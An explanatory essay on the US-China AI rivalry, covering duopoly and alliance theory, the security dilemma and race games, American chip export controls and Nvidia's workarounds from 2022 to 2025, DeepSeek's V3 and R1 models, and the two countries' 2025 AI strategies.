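# The US-China AI duopoly: two opposed strategies and whether the rivalry is stable

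## What makes a race a duopoly, and what would make it stable

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each government sets its AI policy with the other in mind. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the AI world as bipolar. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models, and China had about 15 percent.

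Both governments want the wealth and military strength that AI can bring now, but they also have to think about what may come later. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than people in nearly every field. Some writers believe that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that this possibility alone could set off an arms race.

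The US and China compete across several layers of technology, known in the industry as the AI stack. The bottom layer is energy. The next is chips, a large share of the advanced ones made in Taiwan, followed by the data centres that house them and supply compute, the processing power used to train and run models. The models themselves form the next layer. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose ones at any given time, and open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The top layer is applications, through which AI spreads into firms, public services and machines, a process known as adoption. A country can lead in one layer and trail in another. Because each layer depends on the ones below it, a state that controls the supply of chips can hold back a rival's models. Segal writes that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf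 states hope to gain an edge in some part of the stack and so depend less on Washington and Beijing.

### Two sellers on one street

A duopoly is a market or contest that two players dominate, where each one's best choice depends on what the other does. Each has to guess the other's next move before choosing its own, and knows that the other is guessing too. A monopolist has no rival to consider, and a wheat farmer can ignore the farmer next door because neither can move the price of wheat.

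For decades, economists thought they had proved something close to the claim that the runner-up in such a contest should copy the leader. In 1929 Harold Hotelling imagined two sellers on a straight street, with customers spread evenly along it who buy wherever the price plus the cost of the trip is lowest. If both charge the same price, each seller gains by moving towards the other, because it keeps all the customers behind it and wins some of those in between. The two end up side by side in the middle.

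*On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that the argument fails once the sellers can also change their prices. Two shops on the same spot sell the same thing, so the smallest price cut wins every customer, and the cuts continue until there is no profit left. If the shops are close together but not on the same spot, no pair of prices is stable, because at least one shop would always do better to change its price. The paper then changes one assumption and lets the cost of a trip rise with the square of its length. Prices now settle, and the sellers move to opposite ends of the street to avoid a price war.

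A follower that copies the leader faces the fiercest competition. It may do better by offering something cheaper, free, or aimed at other customers. In AI, that could mean releasing open-weight models for free instead of selling access to the best model, or investing in adoption and leaving frontier development to others.

The comparison with shopkeepers is imperfect because shopkeepers compete for profit, while countries also worry about being attacked. Also, neither country is really a single player. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, by Segal's figures, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A few companies therefore decide much of what the United States does in AI.

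### Are two great powers safer than several?

Scholars of international relations have never settled whether a system of two powers is more stable than a system of many. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that war should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards many. They reasoned that when there are only two powers, every quarrel divides them the same way, and each comes to see the other as simply the enemy. With more powers, opponents on one issue can later be allies on another, so lasting hatred is less likely to develop. Haas (1970) calls this the "interaction opportunity" hypothesis.

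Deutsch and Singer's other reason was that more powers divide each state's attention. With two powers, each can direct all its suspicion at the other, but with five, each has on average only a quarter of its attention for any one rival. If a state must give a rival some minimum share of attention before it moves toward war, fewer states will reach that point when there are more powers. Dividing attention also weakens arms races. In their model, though, systems with many powers still destroy themselves in the long run, only more slowly.

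Kenneth Waltz took the other side in the same year, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), and later summarized his case in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988). He argued that divided attention gets great powers into trouble. When there are only two powers, each knows that the other is the threat and that it must respond itself. This is less clear among several powers, and an ambitious leader can hope that the others will fail to unite, as German leaders hoped before both world wars.

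Waltz also thought two dominant powers could control their allies. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because it could not risk losing its ally. In 1956 the United States could oppose Britain and France over their seizure of the Suez Canal, at little risk to itself. Waltz admitted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he argued that overreaction leads at worst to unnecessary weapons and perhaps some limited wars, while miscalculation among many powers can cause a general war.

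This case relies too heavily on a single example, the Cold War. Waltz himself doubted that having two powers was enough to explain that long peace, and gave much of the credit to nuclear weapons. He also thought it helped that the American and Soviet economies had so little to do with each other, which isn't true of the United States and China.

Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* shows how both sides could be partly right. "Bipolar" can mean that two states hold most of the power, or that most states have joined two hostile camps, and one can happen without the other. Wayman compared both conditions with the record of major-power war from 1816 to 1965. When power was concentrated in two states, the wars that broke out tended to be smaller. When alliances formed two tight camps, war was more likely in the twentieth century, but the nineteenth century did not fit this pattern. These correlations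 are weak evidence because they cover only a few great powers. Still, if the pattern holds for technology, the danger depends partly on whether other countries join an American or a Chinese camp, as well as on how far ahead the two leaders are.

### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that no higher authority protects states, so each looks after its own safety, and many of the steps it takes make others less safe. The others respond in kind. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could raid any coast and cut off any colony, so Germany had reason to worry about them whatever the British intended.

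Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether a state can tell defensive arms from offensive ones, and on whether it is easier to defend or to attack. He calls the situation "doubly dangerous" if the arms look alike and attack is easier, since even a contented state must then behave like an aggressor. If the arms look different and defence is easier, the situation is "doubly stable". He thinks most of history came closest to a middle case in which the arms looked alike but defending was easier.

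Leaders' beliefs matter as much as the facts. In 1914 they thought that attackers had the advantage and rushed to mobilise, but the war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favoured defenders.

AI does badly on Jervis's first test because, from outside, a data centre training a model to design drugs looks much like one training a model to break into networks. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is ahead. Analysts disagree on whether AI favours attack. Some fear that it will help to invent biological weapons or to find the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear deterrence depends on. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects that even a superintelligence would find countermeasures hard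 to overcome.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose each country can either restrain its AI programme or race. There are four possible outcomes, and everything turns on how the players rank them. In the tables, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 its worst, with the American number first. The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
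| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China's position is the same, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each side would gain by breaking the promise.

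The trust game, which Jervis and others call the stag hunt, swaps just two of the ranks:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Joint restraint is now both states' first choice, so neither has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to hold back. But each will race if it expects the other to race. Either outcome can therefore sustain itself, and the states' expectations determine which one they reach.

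The confidence that restraint requires depends on the payoffs. If we treat the ranks as amounts and let *p* be the American estimate of the probability that China restrains, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only one to hold back would be a disaster, and the 1 becomes −5, the United States would need to be more than 87.5 percent sure that China will restrain, even though both sides still like joint restraint best. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence is enough, because with the numbers in the first table racing is worth exactly 1 more than restraint at every value of *p*.

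Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of being the one who held back. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was largely about how dangerous it would be to hold back while the Soviets went ahead. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Jervis also notes that a prisoner's dilemma becomes more like a stag hunt if the players expect to meet repeatedly, since cheating now jeopardises later cooperation. This is less reassuring in AI, where some people expect whoever reaches superintelligence first to win for good.

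Which table fits AI depends on what a government thinks it would get by racing alone. If it expects lasting dominance, it may well prefer racing alone to joint restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If it believes that a superintelligence built in a hurry could escape human control, as Rendall and colleagues fear, winning the race looks much less attractive, and the trust game fits better. Formal models of AI racing include more detailed versions of this choice.

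Planners can also easily overlook one of the four boxes. In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, compared possible outcomes of British and Russian railway building near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. He considered Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but left out the case in which neither built. He concluded that Britain should build.

### Three meanings of "stable"

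People who ask whether the rivalry between the United States and China is stable may mean whether it will remain a contest between two countries. A duopoly can end if a third competitor emerges or one of the two drops out. Segal thinks much depends on what it takes to build a leading model. If it continues to require enormous amounts of energy, compute and capital, and if AI can help build better AI faster, the middle powers may never catch up.

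Arms-race stability, by contrast, means that neither side gains by speeding up its build-up. Jervis asks how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If fifty cents is enough, a rival's extra $100 million leads the state to spend $50 million, the rival responds with $25 million, and the race peters out. If it takes two dollars, the same $100 million leads to $200 million, then $400 million, and the race has no natural end.

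Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first when tension is high. It can hold during an arms race. Britain and Germany competed hard in warships before 1914, but when war came both fleets prepared to defend, because submarines, mines and coastal guns made attack unpromising. The armies prepared to attack, because they believed that whoever moved first would win quickly. Later the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and hit back, so neither could hope to disarm the other. They kept building weapons anyway, which Waltz thought only their domestic politics could explain.

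In AI, striking first might mean hacking or bombing the rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either country would try. Both have nuclear weapons, an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. The risk of an attack would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI had begun to improve itself very fast.

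The three kinds of stability can also conflict. Faster spending by both countries could prolong the duopoly by leaving everyone else further behind, but also worsen the arms race.

### A race, but is it an arms race?

Most researchers who have looked closely at the comparison with nuclear weapons would not use the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, though politicians and journalists often do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age and found broad agreement on this point. The main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the economy. An extra missile does little except make the other side less safe, but a better AI model can also help a hospital or a software firm, and the rival country may buy it, copy it or learn from it.

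For that reason some scholars prefer the term "technology race", and others compare the AI rivalry to the space race, where prestige drove much of the competition. These scholars accept that a technology race can include an arms race in military AI. Autonomous weapons and systems that pick targets are arms in the ordinary sense, and each side's progress gives the other a reason to hurry.

The distinction holds for most of what AI does now, but it would be weaker if a general-purpose model became powerful enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage. Building the model would then be a kind of arming, whatever else it was good for. Governments already face a milder form of this problem with chips. The same processor can train a model that reads medical scans or one that selects targets, so a state that cuts off its rival's supply to slow military AI will slow medical AI too.

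## 2017 to January 2025: national plans, chip controls and DeepSeek

When China's government published its national plan for AI in July 2017, Chinese companies could buy almost any American chip. By the start of 2025, the United States had banned sales of its best AI chips to China and was preparing to ration them for most other countries. That January, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at mathematics and coding. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia, the main American designer, had built to fall just within the rules.

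### China's plan of 2017

In March 2016 more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The next year it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese teenager who was then the best player in the world. Kai-Fu Lee, a Beijing-based start-up investor who once ran Google's business in China, calls these matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into the space race. China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan less than two months after Ke's defeat. That match probably came too late to have prompted the plan, though the 2016 games may have helped to win officials over.

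DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a project that translates Chinese technology policy, gives targets for three dates:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, and a world lead in some technologies | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
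| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The 2030 target became famous abroad, but the plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory and algorithms and trailed developed countries in high-end chips. It listed China's advantages as large stores of data, huge demand for applications and an open market. It also made open-source sharing a basic principle, years before Chinese companies began to release some of the best open-weight models.

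Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), who translated the plan, warned in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* against reading it as a bid for world domination. They saw it as closer to a wish list than to the American moon landing, which had a single clear goal. Some passages were there only to placate ministries whose consent the drafters needed. The plan’s main concerns were domestic, such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country and traffic in crowded cities. Private companies held most of the data and could pay for the best researchers, so they would probably matter more than any plan.

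Elsa Kania, one of the translators, put more weight on defence. The plan called for civilian and military researchers to share their advances under a policy called military-civil fusion, and she thought China might overtake the United States. American officials later paid far more attention to the plan's military passages than to those about hospitals. The plan was written largely for domestic reasons but looked threatening from outside, which is how a security dilemma can begin. It also contained enough about weapons to give that fear some basis.

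### The American response

Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018) popularised the idea of an American and Chinese "duopoly" in AI. According to Fortune's (2018) summary, the book argued that AI was moving from an age of discovery, which rewards brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, which needs competent engineers and a lot of data, and that China had plenty of both.

Creemers and colleagues had already objected that data from one market are often of little use in another. A company with the best Chinese speech recognition cannot necessarily sell the same service in other languages. The argument weakened further when language models came to dominate the field after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. These models are trained mostly on text that companies in both countries can collect from the internet. The scarce input turned out to be compute, where the United States had the advantage.

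Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its *Final Report*, published in March 2021, warned that China could become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change. More than halfway through that decade, American companies still build the strongest models. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. They also proposed talks with rivals about AI's effect on crisis stability, and wanted China and Russia to promise that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

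The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Chapter 14* recommends using export controls to keep sensitive equipment from rivals and to slow the growth of rivals' own industries. Under its plan, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would normally refuse to sell China the machines that print advanced chips. The commissioners warned that overly broad controls can stifle innovation at home. They also opposed cutting most research ties, because 85 to 90 percent of the Chinese students who earned doctorates at American universities stayed in the country afterwards.

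Washington followed the advice on chips much more closely than the advice on research. In August 2022 President Biden signed a law to subsidise chip factories, and the export controls that followed went further than the Commission had proposed. Federal spending on non-defence AI research in 2025 was about a tenth of the recommended sum.

### Why advanced chips are a choke point

A choke point is a stage of production that a few firms control and that their customers cannot easily replace. Training a large AI model requires an enormous number of simple multiplications, many of them at once, so developers link thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can design such chips, and even fewer can make them.

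Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most AI chips, using software mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, but they do not own the factories that make them. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, found in 2023 that only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel could make processors below 10 nanometres on a commercial scale. The nanometre figure labels a generation of chips, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones. These companies' factories depend on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

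The narrowest point is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. After American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to sell EUV machines to China lapse in 2019, as the journalist Paul van Gerven reported. ASML also makes nearly all of the previous generation, called deep ultraviolet immersion machines. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, explains that these are hard to control because a factory can use the same machine for both ordinary and nearly cutting-edge chips.

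CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, also made it hard for customers to leave. Most AI developers had written their software for it, so a company switching to another chip would have had to solve many difficult problems again. In 2022 Nvidia had about 95 percent of AI chip sales in China.

### The controls of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that regulates technology exports, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect in stages from 7 October. The Bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. It also cited China's intention to lead the world in AI by 2030, a target from the 2017 plan that had become part of the American case for chip controls.

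Earlier controls had targeted military buyers. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. The university kept building supercomputers with the same chips, which it obtained through shell companies. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that the Biden administration had given up trying to separate military from civilian customers. If China's policy was to fuse the two, the only sure way to keep the chips from its military was to stop selling them to anyone in China.

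A ban on sales alone might have helped China in the long run, because Chinese chip designers would have won Nvidia's customers and the money to catch up. The administration therefore tried to close each way out in turn:

1. Companies could not sell high-end AI chips to anyone in China without a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse.
2. Chinese firms could not get around this by designing such chips themselves and having them made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, American law covers foreign goods made with American technology. Every advanced chip factory used American machines, so TSMC would have risked losing its suppliers if it had taken such an order.
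3. Making the chips in China would be harder too, because American companies could no longer sell the equipment for advanced factories there. American citizens also needed a licence to help those factories.
4. The controls covered components as well, so that China could not easily build the equipment for itself.

For processors, the limits on equipment started at the 16- and 14-nanometre generations, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced chipmaker, had only just reached 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel. The United States had previously tried to stay two generations ahead, but a few weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that it needed as large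 a lead as possible. With the controls, the United States was trying to push China back below the level China had already reached.

The ban covered only chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials included the data-exchange requirement because a large AI model needs many chips working together. They did not want to ban the processors in games consoles, which are powerful but work alone.

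The 300 trillion figure is for operations on 16-bit numbers. The Bureau calculates a chip's score by multiplying its trillions of operations a second by the number of bits, so the threshold is 300 × 16, or 4,800. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, performs 312 trillion such operations a second, so its score is 4,992, just over the threshold. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 has a score of about 15,800, far above the threshold.

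### Chips just below the line

The ban applied only to chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could legally avoid it by lowering one number. For the Chinese market it made the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 with the same kind of change. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* explains that the rules had never limited the performance of each processor. CSIS (2025) quotes the Bureau's assessment that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

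The limits on equipment also had a gap. In September 2023 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, a generation that the controls were supposed to put out of reach. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used older immersion machines and printed each dense pattern in several passes. TSMC had made its own early 7-nanometre chips this way, although the extra passes raise costs and add chances for error. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were still acquiring the older machines for this purpose almost three years later.

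The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its rules on 17 October 2023. It announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) that interconnect speed would no longer count, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a data-centre chip now needed a full licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored at least 1,600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92.

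Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and a limit on it stops designers from getting around the controls by selling smaller chips in larger numbers. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. A chip half the size would score 2,496, below the total-score limit of 4,800, but its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a licence. If officials had instead lowered the total-score limit to 1,600 for every chip, they would have caught old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips.

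The 2023 rules also covered 43 more countries, to stop buyers from passing chips on to China, and applied to Chinese companies wherever they operated. A subsidiary of Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, would probably not get a licence to import H100s into Saudi Arabia, while a French company there probably would. But CSET noted that the revision did not stop remote access, in which Chinese companies rent the chips from American cloud providers or others based in friendly countries.

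Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned chip designers that if they built a new chip to get around a limit, she would "control it the very next day". Nvidia still did so with its next chip for China, the H20. It had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the thresholds of 2,400 and 3.2 for even the lighter licensing rules. The H20 was much weaker than an H100 for training, but its fast memory suited it to running finished models. The US government did not restrict it until April 2025.

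In December 2024 the Bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory. AI chips sit beside stacks of this memory because a processor can work only as fast as data reach it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, shared the market. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that controlling memory could be more effective than controlling processors, because Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered even the older generation that Huawei's AI chips used. It also shows how hard enforcement had become. Smugglers had handled orders worth more than $100 million, and SMIC used a bridge to move silicon wafers between an advanced factory, which the controls covered, and an older one, which they did not.

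Each American revision of the controls responded to a Chinese workaround or a new Nvidia design, and each left another gap to exploit. The controls still had some effect, because the workarounds took money and time, and SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were still several years behind TSMC's best. A fair criticism is that officials published exact limits that the industry could design chips to meet, then took about a year to respond, during which Chinese companies bought H800s.

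### The three tiers of January 2025

In its last days in office the Biden administration tried to set rules for the whole world. It published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025. The framework tightened the existing controls on chips, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes, and sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
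|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unlimited |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Switzerland | About 50,000 chips per country up to 2027, and more for approved companies |
| 3 | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo, and Macau | Effectively none |

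Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards a country's limit. Large American cloud companies could build more freely in middle-tier countries if they met security requirements, kept at least half of their AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. The framework also controlled exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models, so that a company could not get around the chip limits by exporting the trained model instead. Open-weight models were exempt.

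The tiers addressed two gaps in the earlier rules, which let smugglers buy chips in countries where sales were unrestricted and let Chinese companies rent them there. The administration also wanted to keep most frontier training in the United States and its closest allies, at a time when Gulf states with cheap energy and a lot of money wanted to build very large data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the framework and promised a replacement. The administration said that the framework would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by ranking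 them as second-tier. It had a point about the ranking, since Poland and Switzerland had done nothing to help China get chips, and a middle-tier government had good reason to ask whether Huawei would sell to it with fewer conditions. But withdrawing the tiers did not stop the smuggling or the renting, and the administration went on to negotiate with the Gulf states one at a time.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

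DeepSeek is a company in Hangzhou that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office and a week after the three tiers appeared. Anyone could download both models, and DeepSeek published papers on how it had trained them.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). Its design, called a mixture of experts, contains many small networks and sends each token to the few that suit it best, which saves a great deal of compute. According to the V3 paper, DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

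Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour. The main training run, on 14.8 trillion tokens, used 2.664 million of these. Training the model to handle long documents took another 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek calculated a total cost of $5.576 million by assuming that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour.

News reports often presented the $5.576 million as the cost of building DeepSeek's AI. The paper says that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. At $30,000 each, a plausible price at the time, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, and DeepSeek had many more. High-Flyer had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the 2022 ban. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips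 of the H100's generation, including the versions made for China. The figure is a fair measure of how efficient one training run was, but a poor guide to what a newcomer would have to spend to do the same.

DeepSeek's engineers put much of their effort into working around the H800's slow interconnect, a weakness created by the 2022 rules that could leave chips waiting for each other's data. They set aside part of every chip to manage communication, arranged the work so that data moved while calculations continued, and limited how many machines each token could be sent to. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process.

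R1 is a version of V3 that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had shown the first such model, o1, four months earlier but had not explained how it was made. DeepSeek gave the model problems with answers that a computer can check, had it try each one several times, and rewarded the attempts that did better than average. If one attempt in four is right and scores 1, and the others score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempt then gets a reward of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with positive rewards. Comparing attempts with each other removes the need for a second large model to judge them, which saves more compute.

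An experimental version that learned from these rewards alone improved from solving 15.6 percent of problems in an American mathematics competition at the first attempt to solving 71 percent. The finished R1 solved 79.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for o1. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 71.5 percent, below o1's 75.7 percent. Newer models overtook both within months. DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 at first, but in September 2025 it reported that the additional training had taken 147,000 GPU-hours, which adds $294,000 to the cost of V3 at the same rental price.

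OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If DeepSeek did so, its reported costs also leave out some of what OpenAI spent on building those models.

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Investors reasoned that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good models needed so few. They had overlooked the possibility that cheaper AI would make people use much more of it. By July Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, a record for any company.

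### Had the controls failed?

Many commentators took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed. China was supposed to be years behind, yet a small Chinese company had matched the first reasoning model in four months. They argued that the chip shortage had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient, while the controls deprived American companies of customers. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* makes a related argument that American restrictions on chipmaking equipment pushed Chinese factories to switch to machines from China or other countries, which reduced the revenue American toolmakers had to spend on research. Export controls give a country leverage only while buyers have no other supplier, and imposing them encourages buyers to find one.

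Others thought the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so the model is evidence against the limits of 2022 but only weak evidence about those of 2023. AI chips remain useful for years, so a ban hurts most once rivals have moved to a new generation and the older chips are slow by comparison. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, argued that V3 cost about what one would expect, because training costs had been falling quickly for years. He was defending controls on a competitor, but his argument does not depend on his motives. American companies could also read DeepSeek's papers and use the same methods with far more chips.

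The second view explains more of what happened with V3, since the dates of the chip sales are not in dispute. But tighter controls would not necessarily have kept Chinese models far behind. Chinese companies stayed close to the American leaders over the next two years, although by June 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, which wants stricter controls, found them badly short of the compute they needed to offer their models to the public worldwide. The shortage seems to have limited how many people Chinese companies could serve more than how good their models were. The controls may therefore seem worthwhile to a government that cares about who supplies the world with AI, but they will disappoint one that mainly fears its rival's best model.

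## 2025: the two strategies in writing, and the reasoning behind each

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and China's State Council published instructions for an initiative called "AI Plus" on 26 August. The American strategy is mainly about how to build the best AI and the data centres to run it, while the Chinese strategy is mainly about how to get AI used.

### The American Action Plan

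President Trump introduces the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with a call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025) reports that the plan contains more than 90 federal actions, grouped under innovation, domestic infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.

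Under the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025; full text in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies), private companies are to lead, and the government's main job is to remove obstacles for them. Agencies must find and revise or repeal rules that hold AI back. When they give out AI funding, they should consider how strictly each state regulates AI.

The White House also wants to exempt more data centres from full environmental review, offer federal land for them and their power plants, and keep existing power stations from closing early. Electricity is the weak point, and the White House admits that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid.

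America's AI Action Plan also gives some attention to safety. It describes the inner workings of frontier models as "poorly understood" and proposes a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how to understand and control them. It sets no target for how many people or companies should be using AI by a given date.

### China's AI Plus

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) instructs every province and ministry to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

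These targets are vague because the State Council does not say whether it will count people, companies or machines. Its category of smart devices includes AI-equipped phones, computers, cars and watches, so China could get much of the way to 70 percent as people replace their old phones, even if factories don't change how they work.

The tools are those of Chinese industrial policy: state investment, government purchasing, and national test sites where companies can try out applications. Officials should tolerate failed experiments, and universities should consider giving students credit for work on open-source projects. Computing centres are to be built in western China, where land and electricity are cheap. A follow-up for factories, in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, calls for 1,000 companies to serve as models for the rest.

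Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a panel at Davos that the AI Plus document mentions neither AGI nor chips, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. He was right about AGI, but the State Council does ask in the document for breakthroughs in AI chips and the software that runs on them.

| | United States, July 2025 | China, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
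| Main goal | The most powerful AI systems and global dominance | AI in use throughout the economy and society |
| Government's role | Remove rules, speed up building, buy AI | Set targets, direct provinces, invest, buy AI |
| Targets for adoption | None | Over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030 |
| Open models | Encouraged, but the developer decides | Promoted, with rewards for contributors |
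| AGI | Not a stated goal | Not mentioned |

### What the Five-Year Plan of 2026 changed

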